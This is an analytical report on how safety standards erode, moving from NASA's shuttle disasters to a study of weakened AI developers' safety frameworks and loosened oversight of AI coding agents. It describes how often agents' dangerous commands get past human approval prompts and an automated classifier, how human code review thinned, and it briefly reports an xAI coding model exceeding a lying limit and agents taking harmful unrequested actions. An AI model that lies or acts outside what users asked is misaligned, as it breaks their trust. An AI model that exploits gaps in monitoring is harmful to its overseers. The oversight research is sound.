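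Vaughan's other explanation is structural secrecy, her term for how specialisation, distance and layers of management keep people from knowing what others are doing, even when nobody hides anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and reviewers depended on summaries from the engineers responsible for each one. On the eve of the launch, people at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and those engineers did not know that people elsewhere expected the launch to be stopped. Structural secrecy could also explain omissions from an AI company's changelog.

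The harsher account has real evidence behind it. The commission found that Thiokol had reversed its position "in order to accommodate a major customer". Six months before the accident, Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's management in writing that a similar failure in one of the main joints could kill the crew. In October 1985 his colleague Robert Ebeling began a memo about delays to the repair work with the word "HELP!" Mulloy agreed under questioning that the acceptable level of damage had risen with experience. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the commission believed that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. The philosopher Robert Allinson complained in a hostile review, *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, that Vaughan had reduced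 the decision to bureaucratic routine.

This evidence shows that the managers knew about the damage and that some had read warnings of a catastrophe, but not that they expected one. Hardy would not overrule Thiokol, and even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. According to Vaughan, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the call expecting more damage to the rings but not the loss of the shuttle. The managers therefore seem more likely to have made a mistake than to have knowingly gambled.

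But Vaughan's account is less convincing against the charge that NASA should have known. She writes that most launches had no booster anomalies, which fits the first nine flights much better than those of 1985, when almost every shuttle came back with some. Her finding that nobody broke the rules is not very reassuring either, because the rules let Mulloy waive his own constraint indefinitely. And some people plainly did notice that the standard had moved, though they did not decide when to fly. Ray objected in 1977, and by late 1985 Ebeling was telling colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint.

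### Foam on Columbia

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another crew of seven. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the wing. The original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could damage the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight, and that the tank had shed foam on most of them.

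As with the rings, people came to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. A large piece of foam fell from the same part of the tank in October 2002, but managers let two more shuttles fly, the second of them Columbia, before anyone had finished investigating. Engineers asked for pictures of Columbia's wing in orbit but did not get them, because managers believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described "a pattern of acceptance" without enough engineering to justify it. Even after the accident, NASA did not fully understand why the foam came off, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*.

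NASA had fixed the booster joints that failed on Challenger, and the redesigned joints never failed again, but it had not applied the same lesson to a different part. The resemblance is a little less striking than it looks, because Vaughan worked for the board and helped write its analysis of the organisation. The board's interpretation of the foam strikes is therefore not an independent test of her theory, although the long record of those strikes doesn't depend on her work.

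### Two helicopters over Iraq

At NASA the official standard moved and people followed it, but in other cases the written rule stays the same while practice moves away from it. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The F-15 pilots had flown past the helicopters and mistaken them for Iraqi ones. The crew of a radar plane that was supposed to coordinate all the aircraft did not warn the F-15 pilots.

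Scott Snook, an army officer who studied the case in *Friendly Fire* (2000), found no single failure large enough to explain it. Fighters were supposed to check the area for threats before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters had often gone in first. The helicopters were also using the wrong identification code for that area and had stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters. These habits had caused no trouble for nearly three years.

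Snook's explanation is practical drift. Planners write rules for the rare day when every unit must coordinate closely. On ordinary days the units barely affect one another, so each finds parts of the rules pointless and develops its own way of working. Each also assumes the others still follow the original rules. When the fighters and helicopters met, both crews relied on arrangements that no longer existed.

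The people involved could hardly have noticed this from inside their own units. Even a helicopter crew that knew its code was unusual would have needed to know what the fighter pilots expected. Drift in practice is therefore harder to detect than a series of waivers, which leaves documents behind.

### Rasmussen's boundary

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, offered a more general model in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured everyday work as moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt beyond one, the workload becomes unbearable beyond another, and accidents happen beyond the third.

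People constantly vary how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move work towards the boundary of safe operation. People get plenty of warning of bankruptcy and exhaustion, but they may not discover where the safety boundary is until they cross it.

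Extra layers of protection make the boundary harder to see. Suppose three independent checks each miss one dangerous fault in a hundred, so one in a million gets past all three. The team running the first check relaxes it until it misses one in ten. If the other checks haven't changed, one in 100,000 now gets through, which the team may reasonably accept. But if all three teams reason this way, one in a thousand gets through, making an accident a thousand times more likely rather than the ten times each team assumed.

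Rasmussen's model combines the accumulation view with the pressure view: constant pressure pushes small changes in the same direction, and nobody adds them up. The model is hard to test because researchers, like the organisations themselves, usually can't measure how far an organisation is from the boundary of safe operation. Rasmussen wanted organisations to make that boundary visible to the people doing the work. He thought safety campaigns push work back from the boundary only while they last.

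### Why a near miss feels like a success

Experiments can test parts of these explanations. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission they read about either succeeded, failed, or avoided failure only by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and much higher than after the failure.

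In further experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option, for example when deciding whether to drive a Mars rover on through a possible dust storm. All of them saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group chose the riskier option more often. Its members felt safer, as Dillon and Tinsley put it, even though their estimates of the probability of failure were similar to the other group's.

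The shuttle's successful flights justified some reassurance, but less than people tend to feel. Suppose NASA had initially thought the risk of disaster per flight was equally likely to be 1 in 25 or 1 in 100. The chance of 24 successful flights in a row is about 38% in the first case and 79% in the second, so NASA should have raised its confidence in the lower risk from 50% to about 68%. That calculation also leaves out the burnt O-rings, which were evidence of greater danger.

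The experiments fit Feynman's complaint well, but they fit NASA's reviews less well, where teams of engineers argued over data for weeks. Tinsley has since written that bad leadership sometimes explains why organisations don't learn from near misses, but that more basic psychology also contributes.

### Does gradual misconduct escape notice?

The best-known experiments on gradual change are in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009). In four laboratory studies, participants had to catch other people cheating, for example by checking those people's estimates of how much money was in a jar of pennies. Participants were less likely to object when the cheating grew slowly than when it increased suddenly. An earlier version of the research had 330 participants, according to Reliable Plant's *Study*, a trade-press account.

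This evidence now calls for caution because a Harvard investigation concluded that Francesca Gino, a co-author of the 2009 paper, had committed research misconduct in other work. Journals retracted four of her papers, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. She denies falsifying data. The 2009 paper is not one of the four, but it is listed by Many Co-Authors, a project in which her co-authors report who collected the data for each study and who still holds them. A listing doesn't mean anyone has found a fault in the paper. However, no direct replication by an independent team appears to have been published, so the result is weak evidence.

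The closest independent work is *The Slippery Slope* (2015), in which David Welsh and colleagues gave people chances to cheat for money over several rounds. When the temptation grew gradually, participants cheated at twice the rate of the other groups, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. Welsh and colleagues attributed this to people finding ways to excuse each small step. But the study tested whether people slide into cheating, not whether they notice their standards changing, and a person could slide into cheating while fully aware of it.

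Other results point the opposite way. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, describes four experiments in which people were more willing to take one large corrupt step than to reach the same point gradually. Both findings may be right, because someone may prefer a single bribe to a series of them and also find small lapses easier to excuse. None of these experiments followed a group whose members agreed on a standard and then had to remember it years later, which is the situation at NASA or an AI company.

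### Cases that ended in disaster

On the eve of the Challenger launch, managers made a statistical mistake that students of disasters can easily make too. They looked for a link between temperature and ring damage, but only among flights with damage. Those flights had taken place at anything from 12°C to 24°C, so temperature seemed not to matter. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four launches at 17°C or below had caused damage, compared with three of the twenty at 19°C or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. (That slightly exaggerates the evidence, since it picks the dividing line after seeing the data.)

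Vaughan, Snook and the Columbia board all began with a disaster and worked backwards to the departures from standards that preceded it. Suppose that 90% of organisations let their standards slip, and that 1% have a disaster whether their standards slip or not. An investigator who studied only the disasters would find that nine out of ten followed a period of slipping standards, even though the slipping did not make a disaster more likely.

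The shuttle shows how common exceptions can be. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA had identified 4,222 items whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. Most of those waivers never contributed to an accident. Some were probably sensible, and NASA may just have been lucky with others.

Hindsight adds to the problem. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events ended. Those who knew the ending judged it more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to ignore it. Similarly, a reader who knows that Challenger exploded will pick out Boisjoly's memo from thousands of documents. Vaughan tried to correct for this by reconstructing what engineers knew at each decision, but she still knew which part of the shuttle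 to study.

Many departures from procedure are also harmless, or better than the procedure. When workers in a dispute "work to rule", following every instruction exactly, they often slow an organisation severely. The Black Hawk crews had practical reasons for entering the area early, and researchers who followed them in any of the preceding years might have praised their flexibility. Calling a change "drift" assumes that the original standard was right, which supporters of the learning view dispute.

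These objections weaken the claim that moving standards usually lead to disaster. They do much less to weaken the narrower claim that an organisation can lose sight of its own standard, since NASA's records show that directly. The cases show that this happens and suggest how, but they can't show how often.

### What a fairer study would need

A study could avoid selecting organisations by outcome if it chose them before their outcomes were known. Researchers would copy each standard at the start, record every later change, and count both those that tightened it and those that loosened it. People who did not know the outcome would judge whether each change was reasonable. To find out whether anybody had noticed the changes, the researchers could ask staff every year what the original standard had been and compare the answers with their copy.

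Disasters are too rare to be the main measure. If organisations with stable standards had one serious accident in a thousand years of operation, and those with slipping standards had three, a study would need about 7,800 organisation-years from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Near misses are more common, but an organisation whose standards have slipped may stop recording them, as NASA's booster project did.

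Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) studied US airlines from 1990 to 2007, including years in which nothing went badly wrong. They found that airlines improved after their own or other airlines' accidents, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger. This suggests that organisations can learn without a disaster, but learn least from incidents that give no clear warning, which are the ones most likely to let a standard slip.

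## Which way written AI safety commitments have moved, and whether readers could tell

In September 2026 Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, published a study of slipping standards that compared successive versions of twelve AI developers' safety frameworks instead of starting from a disaster. This method can show whether the developers' promises became stronger or weaker, and whether someone who read only a developer's own account of a revision would have known. It can't show whether the developers kept those promises.

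### How the study worked

Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks, along with companion documents, because a commitment missing from a framework might have moved to one of them. Five of the twelve developers had published only one version. The other seven had made nineteen revisions between them, and Zhu traced twelve of these in full.

Here, a commitment is any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however weakly, from "must" down to "may". Zhu looked for each commitment in the next version and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu put new commitments in a separate category, which brought the total to 710 entries. The results include only changes that are material by the test described earlier, and a commitment that became stronger in one respect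 and weaker in another counts as weakened.

### Three quarters of the changes loosened something

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated them. Leaving out any single developer gives a figure between 67% and 78%, so no one company accounts for the result. Zhu traced 536 commitments from the earlier versions, so about 43% of them were weakened, removed or relocated at the next revision. That is about four times the illustrative 10% used earlier for the ratchet, although a weakened clause, unlike an exempt one, usually still requires something.

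Three of the twelve revisions went the other way. Google DeepMind's April 2026 update from version 3.0 to 3.1 weakened only six of the sixteen commitments it changed, and Meta's revision that month weakened eleven of twenty-four. The third, by xAI, changed only four commitments.

Quoting the 75% alone also makes the changes look more one-sided than they were, because it leaves out 173 new commitments. If every one of them counts as a strengthening, weakenings make up 48% of all changes. That is too generous to the developers, because some additions replaced commitments they had removed. Anthropic's version 3.0 added 26 commitments and weakened or removed 56 of the 69 already there.

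Another problem is that the count gives every change the same weight. Meta added 57 commitments, more than anyone else. It also changed its rule for models that reach the "high" risk threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and listed the change openly. That change probably matters more than most of the 57 additions, though there is a case for it, since Meta must first have strong evidence that the mitigations work.

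The count also doesn't show whether a change was justified. Anthropic dropped its sixfold testing margin because it could not measure such a margin, and this counts as a weakening like any other. If the first frameworks promised too much, as Karnofsky believes, companies that revised them honestly as they learned more would also mostly weaken them.

These figures support the accumulation view less than they might seem to. On that view, commitments erode in small steps, but three large rewrites, Anthropic's in 2024 and 2026 and OpenAI's in 2025, account for 133 of the 230 weakenings. However, the figures leave out most of the smaller revisions, because Anthropic published those with a redline, a copy with every edit marked, and Zhu checked only one of them. That revision, version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, weakened four commitments and added one, although the company described it as mostly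 clarification.

The study also can't measure how often developers restore clauses they have weakened. That rate would best distinguish a ratchet from an even-handed process. Zhu compared each version only with the next and did not follow weakened clauses into later versions. Four of the seven developers have published only two versions, so they have made one revision and have not yet had a chance to restore anything it weakened.

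### What readers could have known

A developer that learns a clause was a mistake has good reason to say so. Zhu therefore classed a material change as announced if a reader of the developer's changelog or announcement would have learned that this commitment had changed in this direction, and as silent if the developer's account didn't identify the change at all.

Some changes are only partly announced. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. It described this in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so a reader would learn that the interval had changed, but not that it had doubled.

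Whether to count these as silent is a judgement, so Zhu reports two rates. If M is the number of material changes, S the number that are silent and P the number partially announced:

strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI, for example, made 42 material changes in its second framework. It announced 18, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate is 24/42, or 57%, and the lenient rate is 10/42, or 24%. Across the eight traced revisions for which developers published any account, they made 392 material changes, of which they announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The strict rate is 64% and the lenient rate 30%. Neither overall rate includes xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions.

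In one of the silent changes, in October 2024, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready. A narrower duty to pause training remained until 2026. But Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the update maintained "our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, so anyone who relied on the changelog would have thought the promise hadn't changed.

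Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only entry in version 2.2 of its policy was cyberattacks. Version 3.0 dropped the list, and Zhu found no mention of this in the company's account of the changes. The removal became important in April, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities.

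Longer explanations didn't help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to about 14,000 words and identified a third of that revision's material changes, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 ran to 358 words and identified half of its revision's. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify a larger share of the changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish this. What readers learn can also depend on which account they find. In March 2025 Anthropic withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. It explained the withdrawal in the policy's changelog, but its web page that tracks revisions described only the promise that replaced it.

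Some edits came with no new version. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file containing its framework, keeping the same name and version number but deleting a few words. As a result, the framework no longer covered models that merely match the most capable ones available. The silent rates don't include such replacements.

### How far to trust the figures

A Claude model did the first pass of coding. Zhu then checked 244 entries individually, had the model repeat the coding three times, and re-examined the 249 entries on which the results disagreed. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No second person coded any entries independently, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the developers under study. The results show no obvious favouritism, since Anthropic's two traced revisions are among the worst for direction, but a second human coder would be more reassuring.

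The models in the final check agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went. They scored at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They scored only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Nearly all the disagreements were about partial announcements.

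This makes some of the results more robust than others. When Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the share of weakenings moved from 77% to 75% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. A claim that 30% of changes are silent therefore depends heavily on how the coder reads vague changelogs. Both rates also depend on the unit of counting. Counting by section instead of by commitment lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

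It is also hard to say whether any of these rates is high, because Zhu had no other industry to compare them with. An airline's summary of changes to its safety manual might leave out just as much.

### Why loosening might be quieter

On the strict reading, developers failed to identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. They missed a larger share of weakenings than of strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, all except Anthropic's first. If a gap in either direction were equally likely in each revision, seven or more of the eight would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time. That is suggestive, though four of the eight revisions contained four or fewer strengthenings.

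Zhu considers two explanations for why changelogs omit weakenings more often than strengthenings. One is the structural secrecy that Vaughan described at NASA. The staff who write a changelog know which changes they intended and miss the rest. This would leave gaps, but it does not obviously explain why more of them are weakenings. The other is decoupling, an idea from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in which an organisation maintains a formal structure for outsiders to see while doing its actual work differently. Such an organisation would describe the safeguards it adds and say less about the ones it loosens, so Zhu thinks decoupling fits the pattern better.

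The evidence for this is weaker than the gap between 70% and 52% suggests. On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Developers mention the subject of a loosened commitment nearly as often as that of a tightened one, but are less likely to make clear which way it moved. Decoupling would predict this vagueness, but the coders agreed least on whether an announcement was vague or clear.

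Structural secrecy can also explain the gap if we assume that people are more likely to record changes they are proud of. Someone who spent months setting up a new review process will remember to put it in the changelog, but nobody is as proud of changing "will" to "may". Zhu accepts that the cause may be this innocent and draws no conclusion about intent. One way to find out would be to ask the people who wrote a changelog which commitments they had loosened. If they could name the ones they had left out, decoupling would be the better explanation.

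### Four changes in their own words

The totals hide how much individual changes differ. Three of the four below loosened a commitment and one tightened it.

| Change | Earlier wording or rule | New wording or rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Controls against "most insider risk" | Controls against "basic insider risk" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No allowance for careless rivals | "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
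| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI that "can or has been used" to speed up progress "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI that "has been used" to speed up progress "from historical rates" |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Outside review of a Risk Report required only in limited cases | Also required whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it |

### Anthropic's sophisticated insiders

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy no longer required the level 3 security standard to protect against any sophisticated insiders. It also defined "sophisticated", which the footnote on insiders in version 2.1 had not done. The definition makes this a larger change than it looks, because it requires no special skill and covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer had to stop the employees best placed to steal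 a model. Anthropic called the number of employees who might be capable of this relatively small, but gave no figure.

The company reasoned that the danger at this level comes from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards is more likely to cause this than theft. For AI that automates research, it was more worried about the AI sabotaging work from inside. Both points are reasonable, but a thief could leak or sell a stolen model, giving many people access to it without safeguards. Outside criminals also often get in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to weaken protection against insiders without also weakening it against outsiders.

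The change took effect on 14 May 2025. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3 protections. Anthropic said it was applying the protections as a precaution and had not yet determined whether the model needed them. It also promised further work on "more sophisticated insider threats". The timing raises the question of whether Anthropic's security would have met the earlier standard, which outsiders cannot answer.

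Anthropic published a redline of the edit and its reasons for it, and called the change "a minor revision". Readers could see exactly which words had changed, but they couldn't judge whether the change was minor without knowing how many employees had access.

Version 3.0 then replaced the whole standard. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its level 3 protections, but it describes the security part only as "a number of noteworthy security controls" and does not list whom they must stop. The policy does cover insiders elsewhere. Anthropic plans to have AI search its development logs for suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also recommends that, once AI research is automated, developers should be able to stop even employees with the highest level of access, but this is part of its advice to the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

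### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI added its clause in the second version of the Preparedness Framework, on 15 April 2025. It presented the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape" and listed it in the changelog. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

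The public acknowledgement is a real constraint because it prevents OpenAI from using the clause quietly. The condition about overall risk is much weaker than it sounds. Once a rival has released a dangerous system with poor safeguards, people who want to misuse one can already do so, and a second such system adds less risk. The condition is therefore easiest to meet when OpenAI would want to use the clause. The last condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, but that level depends on the rival's safeguards.

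According to The Decoder, the update came shortly after reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after the update. It judged that o3 did not reach its High threshold, so the clause did not affect that release. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

The clause was apparently still in force in mid-2026. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and Zhu's collection contains no later version. OpenAI has been revising its safety rules since the Hugging Face incident and may remove the clause.

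Other developers made similar changes. Anthropic had added its own clause about competitors in October 2024, and in September 2025 DeepMind allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Three leading developers adopted some version of the same exception within a year. The pressure view predicts this kind of spread among rivals. The learning view explains it less well, since none of the developers had learned anything new about whether its own safeguards worked.

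### DeepMind's missing number

In version 3.0, published on 22 September 2025, DeepMind removed the "2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. When it announced that version, the company said it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities. Zhu counts this as a partial announcement, because readers would learn that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer.

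The figure in "e.g. 2x" was only an example, but two other edits to the same sentence are harder to dismiss. The old threshold applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress, so DeepMind could have declared that a model had crossed it before anyone used the model that way. The new wording drops "can or", so the acceleration has to happen first. DeepMind also changed the baseline from 2020–2024 to "historical rates". If progress speeds up gradually, each fast year becomes part of the baseline for the next.

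DeepMind made the change about eight weeks before it released Gemini 3. It issued version 3.1 of its safety framework the following April. That revision strengthened more commitments than it weakened, but it is unclear whether it restored the number.

Anthropic has narrowed the definition of its equivalent threshold more than once, but it still specifies a doubling in the pace of progress and gives an example. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective, a doubled pace would make it 81 times more effective, because two normal years of progress would fit into one. Outsiders can argue with a figure like that much more easily than they can argue about whether progress has accelerated "substantially". METR did so in November, when it estimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

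xAI removed a number that had already embarrassed it, the limit on lying that its coding model had exceeded. In June 2026 it replaced the limit with a general statement about acceptable risk and published no explanation. A breach had become erosion, and a future model that lies just as often will no longer break any stated limit.

### A stronger rule on outside review

Since version 3.2 of its policy (29 April 2026), Anthropic must arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if its Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, even when the narrow conditions in version 3.0 don't apply. The Trust must also approve the reviewers, whom the company previously chose on its own.

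Anthropic announced the change fully but gave no reason for it. The change came two months after the rewrite and in the same month as the restricted release of Mythos Preview, so it may have been a response to criticism, to a more dangerous model, or to neither. But it gave an independent body a power that the company can't easily ignore, and Anthropic gave up some control. That makes it better evidence of learning than most of the additions in Zhu's count.

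The rule was still in place in version 3.4. It is weaker than it could be, because the Trust can ask for a review whose findings the public never sees. Version 3.4 also confirmed that Anthropic may split a report among several reviewers, as long as someone reads each part. No single reviewer then needs to see the whole argument, so contradictions between parts could be harder to notice.

### How the frameworks score

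Weakening matters more if the commitments were already modest. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored 54%, so most could have improved substantially without inventing new practices. Low scores are still natural in a field this young, and the benchmark is demanding.

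The gap was largest in governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median was 20%. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This makes erosion harder to detect, because a company that has never stated its limit can accept more risk without changing its written commitments.

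Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that outsiders can't easily tell this from legitimate adaptation when developers don't publish changelogs. Their scores date quickly because developers revise their policies. Anthropic's 34% was for a policy it replaced less than three months later.

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index graded nine companies on their research, reporting and other conduct as well as their policies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. The reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts".

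The panel included prominent researchers who share the institute's concerns about AI, so another panel might well have given higher grades. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions because, for Anthropic and Meta at least, Zhu reproduces the earlier and later wording, and anyone can compare them. Meta still rose from sixth to fourth in the index, which is consistent with its having added dozens of commitments while loosening an important one.

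Mistral is the only developer whose reply Axios reports. It objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can build whatever safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself dangerous. The first point is a fair criticism of some of the grading, although customers who can add controls can also remove them. Neither point addresses the charge about weakened promises, but the reviewers hadn't made that charge against Mistral. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but is not among the twelve developers whose frameworks Zhu collected, and a study of revisions can't detect failings at a company that has no framework.

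## Exceptions for speed, reliability and defence in the oversight of AI

The safety frameworks that Zhu compared contain very little about checks on everyday work, such as having a person look at a command before an AI agent runs it. Companies can drop these checks without editing a framework, and in 2026 AI developers and their customers dropped many of them. They gave the usual reasons: people were too slow, the checks stopped useful work, or defenders needed the same tools as attackers.

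### Approving 97 commands in 100

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on its user's computer. It used to ask by default before every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a classifier checks actions instead of the user. It blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems, and lets the rest run without a prompt.

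Anthropic had a good reason for introducing auto mode. It reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of approval prompts, and that people who click "approve" all day stop paying attention. Some had turned the prompts off altogether. Anthropic intended auto mode mainly for them, since a fallible check is better than none. It conceded that the change was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully read every command.

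Within five months the exception had spread from those users to most others. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode. An October update extended the default to most Claude apps. In August, large corporate customers still had to opt in, but Anthropic planned to switch their default too.

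By August the approval rate had reached 97%. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, but people often reject a plan because they want something else, rather than because it seems dangerous. Users' settings are better evidence. By June about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules had nearly the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions began with every prompt switched off.

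Anthropic also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Testers did worse as they tired, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty prompts. Keeping both checks would hardly have helped, since the testers stopped only six commands that auto mode allowed.

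On these figures, people let through 86% of dangerous commands and the classifier lets through 11%. An agent in auto mode would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands for as many to get through as with human review. That is a comfortable margin, but auto mode exists to let agents do more, and the extra work will use up some of it.

The experiment probably understates how well people perform. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a wrong click had no consequences for them, and a developer guarding a real customer database may check more carefully. Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users mostly chose their own mode, and different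 kinds of people may have chosen each one.

A more basic problem is the standard Anthropic used, which was whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That is a sensible test for a company that wants fewer accidents in the short term, but it compares the new check with an old one that had already weakened, much as NASA's staff compared each flight with earlier flights instead of with the design. It is much less clear that auto mode is safer than a person who reads each command, which is what the original default was supposed to provide. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they now have to remember to turn that review on.

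For many users, though, auto mode tightened oversight. It sets aside the broadest rules they had written, so the classifier now checks commands that previously ran unchecked. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Oddly, though, only users who had never changed the setting moved to auto mode automatically. Those who had chosen a different default, including no prompts at all, might at most see a message asking if they wanted to switch.

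### Three times the code, half as many reviewers again

At most software companies, a colleague reads a programmer's changes before they go into the shared program. The programmer submits them as a pull request, and the colleague comments on it or approves it. This practice becomes hard to maintain when AI writes code faster than anyone can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. They doubled the number of pull requests per engineer, which was the measure he had chosen. Total pull requests tripled because more people were also contributing code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

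| | Before or early in the AI rollout | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed a smaller percentage of pull requests in April 2026 than in early 2025, but more than twice as many in total. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. People had reviewed about 89 of the 100, and now reviewed about 211 of the 310. A manager could truthfully have reported that human review had doubled, even though the number of pull requests that no person reviewed had grown ninefold, from about 11 to about 99.

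The best argument that the exception was reasonable is that the share of changes the company later reversed did not rise. He and his colleagues treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because reversals don't capture security holes and design faults that take years to cause trouble. The total number of changes also tripled, so a constant share means about three times as many bad changes.

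A third of the company's code ended up with no human reader, though nobody seems to have decided this at the start. Reviewers fell behind, more and more of them approved changes without comment, and AI systems took over the rest of the reviewing. The company began to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval as a matter of policy only late in the study, after the practice had taken hold.

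This company makes customer support software, so its mistakes are unlikely to endanger the public. At organisations that build AI, the decline has been milder. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those made with it. For developers the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell below 30%, from an already low rate of about 50% before coding agents arrived.

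Reviewers also commented less. By June 2026, they were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes made without AI. The drop on code written without AI suggests that reviewers were partly tired or hurried, though the code may also have had fewer obvious faults.

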